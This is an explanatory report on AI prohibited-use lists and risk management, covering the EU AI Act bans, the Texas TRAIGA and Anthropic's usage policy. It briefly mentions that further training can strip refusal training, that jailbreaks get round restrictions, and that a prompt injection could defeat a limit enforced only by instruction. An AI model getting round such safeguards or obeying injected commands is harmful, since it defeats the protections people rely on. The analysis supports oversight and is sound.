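# Prohibited-use lists and continuous risk management across the AI system lifecycle

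## What are prohibited-use lists and lifecycle risk management?

A prohibited-use list names the purposes for which nobody may use or supply an AI system, whatever precautions they take, unless the list states an exception. Lifecycle risk management is the process of finding the ways a system could cause harm, estimating how likely and how serious each one is, and reducing the ones that matter. The organisation responsible for the system continues this work from the first design until it retires the system. Legislatures, AI companies and standards bodies rely on one or both.

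The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of practices and requires risk management for a larger group of sensitive uses. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's official overview, *Artificial intelligence act*. Legislators have since postponed the duties for the larger group until December 2027 at the earliest. AI developers also have their own lists of prohibited uses, called usage policies or acceptable use policies, which customers accept as part of a contract.

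The EU AI Act defines risk in *Article 3* as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a frequent nuisance may rank below a rare error that kills someone. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, takes a definition of risk management from the general standard ISO 31000: "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". These activities include choosing safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit a harm, and deciding whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

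A prohibition removes that last decision, since no amount of testing makes a banned use acceptable. But some bans themselves depend on an estimate of risk. For example, *Chapter II* of the EU AI Act, which contains the prohibitions, bans manipulative techniques only if, among other conditions, they cause someone significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A company therefore has to do some risk assessment to find out whether the ban applies.

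### Banned, conditional and unrestricted uses

Most schemes sort AI uses into three groups. Some uses are prohibited. Others, usually called high-risk uses, are open to anyone who meets stated conditions, such as testing, human review or disclosure. The rest are unrestricted. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the company's Claude models, covers uses in all three groups. A customer may not use Claude to suggest whom the police should arrest. A bank may use it to recommend approving or refusing a loan, provided that a qualified person reviews the recommendation and can change it, and that the bank tells the applicant it used AI. Anyone may ask Claude how investing works.

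The EU's official diagram is a pyramid with four levels because it splits the conditional group in two. According to the Council of the EU, "unacceptable" uses such as social scoring are at the top. Recruitment and lending are "high risk" and require rigorous testing, transparency and human supervision. Chatbots are "limited risk", and their suppliers mainly have to disclose that AI is involved. Spam filters and video games are at the bottom, where the Act adds no duties.

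A use described as "unrestricted" is one that the list in question does not restrict, but ordinary law still applies to it, and developers usually write that into their contracts. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found that all of them prohibit users from generating content that breaks the law.

### Uses, outputs, capabilities and customers

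The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring prohibits a use in the strict sense, though people often speak of banning a use when a rule restricts something else. The Act forbids rating people over time on their behaviour or personality where the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of their lives. The software may produce only a number, and the practice is illegal because of what someone does with that number.

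Other rules depend on what the system produces. A prohibition in the same chapter, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Even here, the image alone is not enough to determine whether the prohibition applies, because it does not show whether the person consented.

A capability is what a model is able to do, regardless of who is asking. Klyman recounts that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reduced the amount of erotic material in GPT-4's training data so that the model would learn less of it. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests. That is a weaker restriction, because refusal training probably leaves much of the underlying ability in place, and researchers have shown that further training can remove the refusals.

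Finally, a developer can refuse to serve certain customers. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced that the company would no longer serve firms more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. These firms may not use Claude for any purpose, even proofreading a letter. Anthropic's usage policy, by contrast, does not exclude entire industries. An arms manufacturer may use Claude to tidy up a spreadsheet but not to design a missile.

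The distinction matters because each restriction needs different evidence. Ownership records can show whether a customer is eligible, testers can probe a capability before release, and a filter can scan outputs. A use is harder to establish because the same request can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic's rules allow searching a computer system for security holes only with the owner's authorisation, and a filter that reads only the text of the request cannot reliably determine whether the user has it. Anthropic therefore lets security professionals apply for adjusted safeguards, and under its policy a blocked output does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

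### Providers, deployers and general-purpose models

Two parties usually share responsibility for a system. The provider develops it, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work or service. For example, a software firm that builds and sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool is a deployer. Someone using AI for purely private purposes is neither. The Act also defines lesser roles such as importer and distributor, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how an organisation can move from one role to another.

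Regulating only the software firm or only the supermarket would leave a gap. The firm chose the training data and can change the model, but it does not know whether a store manager reads the applications or simply rejects the bottom half of the ranking. The supermarket knows this but cannot change the model. Under Recital 65 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the law's articles, the provider should describe in the instructions for use any known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, so that the deployer can take them into account.

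Much depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider says it is for. Under the EU AI Act, sales material and promotional statements count as well as the manual, so it is hard for a provider to advertise a use and then disclaim it in the small print. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If the provider sold the ranking as an aid to human judgement, the manager who rejects half the applicants unread is a fair example of such misuse.

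All of this assumes a product with an intended purpose. A general-purpose model, as the Act defines it, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products, so its developer cannot state an intended purpose in any useful sense. Legislators therefore set separate requirements for models. The four risk levels apply only to AI systems, as *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out. A company that builds a general-purpose model into a hiring tool becomes the provider of that tool, which does have an intended purpose. For the most advanced models, the Act adds the concept of systemic risk, which depends on what a model can do and how widely its effects could spread.

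Ebers (2024) asked whether rules for general-purpose models contradict the risk-based approach of the rest of the law. The worry has some force, because it is difficult to estimate the probability of a harm before anyone has chosen the use that would cause it. Measuring capabilities is a substitute for that estimate. Developers have made a similar substitution in their frontier safety frameworks, the published rules by which they assess and contain severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. In usage policies, developers address the same problem by listing some uses they prohibit, even though they cannot list everything their models are for.

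### Where each instrument acts in a system's life

The lifecycle of an AI system runs through design, data collection and training, testing, release, operation, change and retirement. For the hiring tool, the provider first decides what the tool should do and for whom. It gathers records of past applications, trains a model on them and tests the result. At release, it gives the tool to supermarkets with instructions and a contract. The supermarkets operate it, perhaps for years, while the provider updates the model or extends it to new kinds of job, until someone eventually switches it off.

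A ban applies at a few of these points. It is easiest to apply at design, when the provider can compare the proposed purpose with the list before writing any code. The EU's ban on intimate images affects engineering more than most bans do. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the provisional deal of May 2026 covers systems made for the purpose, deployers who use them for it, and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images. The maker of an ordinary image generator therefore has to consider the ban while building its safeguards. At release, the ban becomes a contract term in the terms of service or the model's licence. In operation, enforcement depends on detecting prohibited uses. Anthropic, for instance, monitors use and may warn customers, limit their access or cut them off.

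Risk assessment continues through every stage of the lifecycle. For the hiring tool, it starts with identifying who could lose out, then checking whether some groups are missing from the old application records and whether the model makes more mistakes about them in tests. At release, the provider decides which residual risks to disclose. Once supermarkets are using the tool, the provider carries out post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of data on how a system behaves after release, and feeds the results back into the assessment. An update can reopen questions that earlier tests had settled, and retirement raises new ones, such as what happens to the stored applications. Returning from monitoring to assessment makes risk management the "continuous, iterative process" that Recital 65 calls for.

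The same loop can add uses to a prohibited-use list. Anthropic has committed to revising its policy as it learns of risks it had not anticipated, so it may later ban a harmful use that it finds through monitoring.

The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions, according to the July 2026 wording of its scope rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A company that shelves a prototype after laboratory work therefore has no duties under the Act for that prototype. Once the high-risk duties apply, however, a company that sells a high-risk system must have managed its risks from the beginning of development.

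### Where the instruments come from

Acceptable use policies are older than commercial internet access. Kahin (1990) reported in *Commercialization of the Internet* that from 1988 a draft policy limited traffic on the NSFNET backbone, a computer network that the US National Science Foundation supported, to "scientific research and other scholarly activities". Use of the backbone was growing by 15 to 20% a month, and Kahin described concerns that commercial services would overload a subsidised network and compete unfairly with private ones, rather than concerns about dangerous content.

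Partan (1992), in *Re*, a message to a mailing list, reproduced the full text of a later version of the policy. It has a general principle, a list of acceptable uses and a short list of unacceptable ones, including most for-profit activity and "extensive use for private or personal business". Researchers could announce a new product for use in research, but could not advertise it. The policy prohibited any use it did not allow: "Use for other purposes is not acceptable." Today's AI policies mostly do the opposite and allow whatever they do not forbid. The foundation also expected connecting networks to write their own policies, much as a company that rents out AI models through its cloud service now adds its own policy to the developer's. Between the two periods, Klyman notes, websites, schools, employers and social media companies all adopted such rules, and some public libraries forbade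 patrons to make untraceable guns on the library's 3D printer.

Risk management came from engineering. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* traces structured methods for product development to the decades after the Second World War, when aviation and nuclear power gave engineers reason to work out failures in advance. European directives placed a general duty on medical device makers to analyse risk. The first European standard, EN 1441, covered only identifying hazards and estimating risks. It became an international standard in 1998, almost unedited. The whole process, including monitoring risks after production, was not covered until the first full edition of ISO 14971 in 2000.

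The AI Act's wording draws on this tradition. The Act's definition of risk is almost identical to the one in ISO 14971, and Recital 65 explains foreseeable misuse with a phrase, "readily predictable human behaviour", that also appears in the medical standard's definition. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) defines harm as injury, or damage to property or the environment, but the Act also includes harm to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. A manufacturer can count burns per thousand treatments far more easily than infringements of a right. The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the levels to them.

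### Who writes the rules, and what they can compel

Legislation can bind people without their agreement. The AI Act applies even to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their systems, and regulators can fine offenders a percentage of worldwide turnover or a set amount, whichever is higher. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

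Developers can bind only those who accept their terms, and the usual penalty for breaking those terms is loss of access. Klyman observes that this penalty is hard to impose for developers who publish their model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone can download the model and run it where the developer can't see. Each company alone decides which restrictions to adopt, and the 30 policies Klyman studied contain 127 distinct ones. Companies can also make exceptions. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to agree to different restrictions with some government customers.

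Standards from bodies such as ISO, a worldwide federation of national standards organisations, are voluntary until a law or contract relies on them, which happens often. Before selling a product, a provider may have to show that it meets legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) describes how medical device makers use "state of the art" measures as evidence in this procedure, and predicts that providers of high-risk AI will do the same. The legislature decides which AI systems count as high-risk. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) draws on many ISO standards for its method of checking risk management, but stresses that none of them determines whether a system is high-risk.

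An audit is the way to find out whether an organisation follows the rules, regardless of who wrote them. It is a structured check of evidence against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding.

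## Which uses of AI does the law ban, and why ban them instead of managing the risk?

All ten of the EU AI Act's bans are in Article 5. Eight have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added bans on two kinds of sexual material, and these bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Nine of the ten cover selling a system in the EU, putting it into service there and using it, while the ban on live biometric identification by police covers only use.

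| Practice | Conditions for the ban | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation or deception | It distorts someone's decision and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | None |
| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same distortion and harm | None |
| Social scoring | The score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | None |
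| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |
| Building face recognition databases | The images come from untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring emotions | The person is at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data | The system infers race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data; some police work |
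| Live remote biometric identification | Police use it in publicly accessible spaces | Searches for certain victims and missing people; imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks; suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Intimate material | It realistically shows an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented | Edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity |
| Child sexual abuse material | It meets the definition in a 2011 EU directive | People with a legal right to handle it, such as investigators |

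Most of these bans depend on circumstances that nobody can determine from the software alone, so the Bundesnetzagentur tells companies to assess each case separately. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published guidelines on the original eight bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are well over 100 pages long, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law-firm summary. They are non-binding, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) notes, so a court may interpret the law differently.

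### Emotion inference at work

The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions, such as anger or boredom, in workplaces and educational institutions, unless they are used for medical or safety reasons. The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions. An airline may therefore monitor whether its pilots are falling asleep.

The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, which are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as voice or facial movement. The ban's text does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, and the guidelines read the two together. On that reading, an employer may use software to infer mood from the words of an email, but not from the rhythm of an employee's typing. The Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace. It also reads the medical and safety exceptions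 narrowly. A system that monitors staff for signs of burnout does not qualify as medical, and safety covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft.

The guidelines include a borderline case of a call centre that uses software to detect anger in voices. If the software analyses employees, the ban applies, because the software infers emotion from biometric data in a workplace with no medical or safety purpose. ThePrint reported this as one of the headline examples when the guidelines came out. If the software analyses only callers, for instance to help staff cope with an angry customer, the European Commission considers it lawful, but it counts as high-risk. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list of bans, explains that emotion recognition outside work and education is high-risk and that deployers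 must tell people they are exposed to it.

The guidelines also allow the call centre to analyse employees' voices to train them, as long as the results never reach the personnel department or affect their job. The Act does not clearly provide for this, since it makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. The concession also means that an inspector checking whether the system is legal has to find out whose voice it analyses and who sees the results, because the vendor's code may be identical in all three situations.

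### Social scoring

The social scoring ban covers companies as well as governments. A system breaches it only if it rates people over time and the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unrelated to the context the data came from, unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour. According to ThePrint, the guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that scores people using unrelated data such as their origin or race.

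Car insurance is a harder case. Some insurers set premiums using telematics, a device in the car that records speed and braking. They evaluate drivers' behaviour over months and charge risky drivers more, which is unfavourable treatment, so most of the ban's conditions are met. The Commission still treats this pricing as lawful if the increase in the premium is proportionate to the risky driving, because driving data are relevant to the risk of an accident. It reaches the opposite conclusion about a life insurer that obtains spending data from a bank and uses them to raise premiums or refuse customers, because those data have nothing to do with eligibility for life insurance.

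Both insurers would have to argue about relevance and proportion, which are matters of degree. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for motor insurance, a gap that several respondents to a Commission consultation criticised. The car insurer's telematics tariff is therefore illegal if the premium is disproportionate, but otherwise carries none of the Act's high-risk duties.

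### The new bans and the duty to have safeguards

The ban on intimate material covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict the person in sexually explicit activity. It does not apply to cartoonish bodies or to pictures in which the intimate parts are covered, so generating a picture of a colleague in a bikini does not breach it, even if the picture is humiliating. Virtual fitting rooms and medical imaging remain legal if they expose nothing intimate or if the person has explicitly consented.

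The ban on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent and covers wholly synthetic material, but a recital allows for the work of investigators and of testers who check whether a system complies.

A provider breaches either ban if it supplies a system intended to generate the material, such as an app advertised as able to undress people in photographs. Anyone who sells a system for generating consensual adult images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the people shown.

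A provider can also breach the bans unintentionally if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, users can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. The European Parliament and Council list examples in a recital: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and letting people report it.

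A company might sell a photo editor in which users type the change they want. Undressing someone is an obvious misuse, so the company can foresee it. To find out whether the result is reproducible, the company has to test many prompts, including indirectly worded ones, on many photographs. It then adds filters and repeats the tests to see how often such images still appear. After release, it has to look for new ways around the filters and block them. These steps are risk management, so the company's lawyers cannot say whether Article 5 bans the product until they have seen the engineers' test results.

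The law sets no acceptable failure rate for safeguards. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital is a little more lenient and accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Under either standard, someone has to judge the residual risk, and a filter that is adequate in 2026 may fall behind the state of the art by 2028. An ordinary photo editor is not on the high-risk list, so without this ban its provider would have no comparable duty. Hiring tools are on that list, but their providers' risk management duties don't begin until December 2027.

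Some products would probably fail such a test. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes how a European watchdog tried nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Seven of them undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt. If a plain prompt is enough, the provider will struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable or required technical skill.

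Publicly downloadable models are harder to correct because the developer cannot repair copies on other people's computers. The legislators therefore require only that corrective measures be reasonable for the way the provider distributes the system, and they name open-source releases as an example. That seems fair to developers, but it leaves victims with less protection from these models.

The rule for deployers is narrower, because they breach the bans only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. A design studio that retouches landscapes with a badly protected image generator does not breach them, even though the provider may have sold it illegally, and neither does a user who gets a prohibited image by accident. Someone who deliberately bypasses the safeguards of a well-protected system to make the material does. But private users are not deployers, so a teenager who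 makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home probably falls outside Article 5. Criminal law has to deal with that case, and the legislators state that the new bans do not prevent prosecution.

### How the list changes

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of bans in Article 5 needs amending. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list on its own, within limits, but only Parliament and the Council can change the bans, by passing a new law. The Commission's first review appeared on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force.

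For that review, the Commission would consider a new ban only if two conditions were met. A new or emerging practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without being on the current list, and other EU laws must leave a gap. The second condition came up when one member state proposed considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission replied that existing laws seemed to cover the danger sufficiently, and put the matter on a list for monitoring.

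At a meeting in May 2025, most of the member states present saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was lack of experience, since the original bans had applied for only three months and enforcement was more than a year away. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to the Commission's public consultation proposed additional bans. The Commission reports that a significant number of respondents considered the list sufficient, but according to a footnote, it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. The consultation is therefore weak evidence of support for the existing list.

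The second half of the review offers less support for the status quo. Commission staff examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development and based mostly on media reports. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or covered by other EU laws. Staff selected about 30% of the total for closer analysis, and roughly two thirds of those concerned the bans or similar practices, which works out to some 750 incidents. The Commission warns, however, that the database summaries were often too short to classify with confidence.

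The incidents that stood out involved scams and sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. The existing bans on manipulation and exploitation may cover the scams if the financial harm is significant. The Commission concluded that the existing bans did not cover the deepfakes, because the systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The deepfakes therefore meet the first condition. On the second condition, the Commission noted only a "potential regulatory gap", and it said that a more substantive evaluation of Article 5 would have to wait until the bans had applied for at least a year.

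By then Parliament and the Council had already settled the matter. The Commission had proposed the omnibus in November 2025, mainly to postpone the high-risk duties. Spain then suggested adding a new ban to it, and pressure grew after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people on a large scale. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records that in February Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, though Slovenia warned against duplicating other laws. Finland opposed adding bans because they could delay the package. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May, 13 days before the Commission sent its review to the Council.

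The governments had said "no change" a year earlier, so they did not exactly contradict themselves. But the sequence suggests that the yearly review had little influence on the first expansion of the list, which owed more to a scandal and a bill that happened to be under negotiation.

### The case for a ban

Legal scholars discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, argued that the main difference is whether lawmakers work out the content of the law before people act or leave it to a court afterwards. Working it out beforehand takes more work at the start, but people can then find out easily what the law requires. Rules therefore make most sense for conduct that is common and similar each time.

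The ban on untargeted scraping for face databases comes close to this ideal. A start-up can read it before writing any code and choose another product. Under a duty to manage risk, the same start-up would have to assess the harm, select safeguards, document them and wait to learn whether a regulator agreed. It would also be the first to judge a product it hopes to sell, which is a good reason not to rely on its assessment alone.

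Bans may also deter more than risk-management duties do, because the authority does not have to show that the provider's risk assessment was poor and the maximum fine is higher. Supporters of the new bans argue that they act earlier. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said victims had previously been left to seek a remedy after finding an image, and that the ban stops the abuse "at source". A removal order cannot undo the harm done while classmates were sharing the picture. The ban is too new for anyone to know whether it stops the apps.

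The most fundamental argument for a ban is that safeguards cannot make some harms acceptable. Risk management is good at reducing errors, but errors are not the main objection to social scoring. If a city denied people housing because they had quarrelled with their neighbours, a more accurate record of the quarrels would not make the practice fairer, and might make it worse because fewer people would escape it. The Commission makes the same point when it says the listed practices violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature".

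This argument fits some bans better than others. The recital on emotion inference relies partly on doubts about the science, including that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Those doubts are about error, so better technology could weaken them. The recital's other reason, the unequal power between employer and employee, would remain even if the software made no mistakes. People who find only the first reason convincing should prefer accuracy requirements to a permanent ban.

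### The case against

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains why any rule will sometimes fail to serve its purpose. If a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance, the rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out well-behaved dogs, and under-inclusive because it lets in noisy customers.

Article 5's ban on emotion recognition is both too broad and too narrow. The Commission's guidelines treat a tool that infers the emotional tone of a team's video calls as illegal even if its purpose is to prevent conflict, and the Act makes no exception for a team whose members all want it. But border guards may use emotion recognition on asylum seekers, who have less power than most employees, if they comply with the high-risk rules. Several respondents asked the Commission to ban this use. It declined because it had no evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient, but those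 rules do not apply until December 2027, so there cannot yet be evidence of how well they work. A use can therefore stay off the prohibited list for years without anyone having shown that the high-risk rules protect people.

The ban on intimate material may also miss much of the trade in such images. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the parliament's female members. That total calls for caution because it includes leftover search results and pages whose content may never have existed. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to an undressing app next to a named person's biography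 or portrait. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues want the new rules to explicitly cover such pages and the misuse of downloadable models.

Exceptions can weaken a ban. Police may use live facial recognition to look for kidnapping victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent attack, and to find suspects in a list of serious crimes. They need a national law that allows it and prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and request it within 24 hours. This looks more like a high-risk use with strict conditions than a prohibited one. A city that wants to use the exceptions also has to install the cameras and software in advance, so the equipment is available every day. The limits may still be worth having, but calling them a ban misrepresents what the police may do.

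The usual complaint about rules is that they are slow to revise, since lawmakers have to foresee each problem or return to it later. The new bans are a partial counterexample. The governments were discussing Spain's proposal in February 2026, and the bans applied by December, though that speed led to a different complaint.

### Were the additions rushed?

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, urged Parliament to reject the whole package. The groups accept that the harms are severe. But they object that legislators added the bans to a simplification bill when Article 112 already provided a procedure for reviewing the list, and that the people affected were not properly consulted. They also suspect that a popular ban made a package of delays and weaker safeguards look protective.

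The objection about Article 112 is not very strong legally. The article requires the Commission to review the list, but it does not stop Parliament and the Council from amending the law at other times, and any ban proposed after a review would have needed their approval anyway. The objection is stronger as a criticism of the drafting quality, because a separate proposal would have given sex workers, researchers and software developers more opportunity to find problems in the wording.

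EDRi worries that providers will filter too much, including legal adult content and information about sexual health, and that a company could become liable merely because someone "jailbreaks" its general-purpose system, or gets round its restrictions. The European Parliament and Council respond to much of this in the recitals, saying that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images, that safeguards need only be reasonable and adequate, and that the ban concerns realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. A jailbreak that requires significant technical modification does not count against the provider.

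These replies deal with liability better than with over-filtering. A company that faces a €35 million fine for filtering too little, and none for filtering too much, has an obvious reason to block a breast cancer leaflet along with the abuse. The protection for safety testers is also limited, because the recital mentions only child abuse material. People who test the safeguards against intimate images can avoid the problem by using invented faces or consenting volunteers, but the law could easily have said so.

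EDRi's complaint about exports applies to the older bans too. A company based in the EU may develop a banned system and sell it abroad. The recitals on the new bans do not discuss this. A defender of the Act could reply that it rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and that export controls, which the EU has for some surveillance technology, are the proper instrument for sales abroad. That explains the gap but is hard to reconcile with the main argument for bans, because if social scoring violates human dignity by its nature, it does so in any country.

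### Texas and the question of intent

Texas chose a different test in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026. Several of its bans depend on what the developer or deployer meant to do. The law bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, unequal results alone do not prove intent to discriminate. The ban on social scoring applies only to government bodies, so it would not affect either of the insurers discussed above.

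The difference from the EU is clearest for sexual images. Texas bans developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This covers an app that only undresses people, but not a general photo editor without safeguards, because the editor has other purposes. The same editor would probably be illegal in the EU under the test of foreseeability and missing safeguards.

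The intent test protects developers of general-purpose systems from liability for other people's misuse, as EDRi wanted, and the protection extends much further. But intent is hard to prove, and a company can avoid the strictest wording by adding a second function to its app. Negligent companies, which may well cause more harm than malicious ones, face little risk of liability under these provisions.

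Texas still gives developers a reason to manage risk, because a company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing or substantially complies with the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the EU, by contrast, poor safeguards can turn an otherwise legal product into a banned one. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the state's law, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have corrected but did not, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it cannot correct, plus daily penalties if the violation continues.

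### Fines, powers and first cases

A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is whichever is lower, so an app maker with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €140,000. This seems a weak deterrent for makers of undressing apps, many of which are probably small firms. The omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies for most breaches of the Act, but not for breaches of the bans.

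The bans existed for 18 months before anyone could fully enforce them. According to the European Commission, the enforcement rules for Article 5 did not apply until 2 August 2026, and member states were still choosing their authorities that May. In the meantime, people harmed by a banned practice could go to court, but they had no regulator to investigate for them.

National authorities now share enforcement with the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A developer that sells an image generator based on its own model will usually answer to the AI Office, while a small firm that builds an undressing app on somebody else's model will answer to a national authority. The AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, order a company to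 give it access to a system, and make a company's promises legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. These powers are of little use against an anonymous operator outside the EU, and Shultz and colleagues report that most of the harm occurs on small sites that are often offshore.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, a press release of 2 December 2026, mentions no fine or completed case under any part of Article 5. It announces a complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises, and draft guidelines on the new bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Providers must therefore comply before they know the Commission's final interpretation of "reasonable and adequate". On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's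 law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. It did so because app stores are often the main way people reach these apps.

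## What do AI companies forbid their users to do?

Anthropic's Usage Policy bans some uses that Article 5 does not prohibit, such as designing a missile with AI or generating pornography with the consent of the people shown. The policy's current version took effect on 12 November 2026 and covers anyone who submits a prompt to Claude, including companies that buy access through a cloud provider and the people who use those companies' products.

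### The three tiers of Anthropic's policy

Fifteen sections of Anthropic's policy contain universal prohibitions, which apply to every user and every use. Some cover conduct that is criminal almost everywhere, such as child abuse, fraud and attacks on power grids. Others cover subjects on which national laws differ, including weapons, surveillance, disinformation and sexually explicit content. The section on platform abuse partly protects the company's business, for example by barring customers from training another AI model on Claude's output without permission.

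The second tier sets conditions for high-risk uses. It covers 11 areas in which Claude might recommend something about a particular person:

- **Professional advice:** legal, medical and financial.
- **Money and housing:** credit, insurance, and decisions about tenants and home buyers.
- **Work and education:** hiring, pay, shifts and dismissal, as well as admissions, important exams and professional licences.
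- **Public and essential services:** access to healthcare, government benefits, and rulings on legal disputes or immigration status.

In all 11 areas, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The company must also tell the person affected that AI was involved, but it need not name Claude. The policy calls for "meaningful" review but sets no minimum time per case, so a reviewer could approve every recommendation after only a brief look.

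Some decisions in the applicant's favour are exempt from the requirement for human review. If the law allows it, an insurer may pay a claim, or a government office may grant a benefit, on Claude's recommendation without human review. The exemption does not cover partial payments. It seems sensible to relax the rule here, because the applicant gains nothing from waiting and the organisation bears most of the cost of a mistake.

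The 2026 version also sets conditions for machines that act on Claude's output without human approval. These conditions apply to six kinds of physical action: moving through spaces people share, applying force that could injure someone, controlling hazardous energy or materials, acting on the human body, controlling safety systems such as fire alarms, and running industrial processes. A household device is exempt if it stays within the manufacturer's safety limits and could cause nothing worse than discomfort.

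Nobody can approve every movement of a robot arm in advance, so other controls apply. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Limits such as those on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that does not depend on the model. If the only speed limit were an instruction to Claude, a single misjudgement or a prompt injection (a hidden command in material the model reads) could defeat it.

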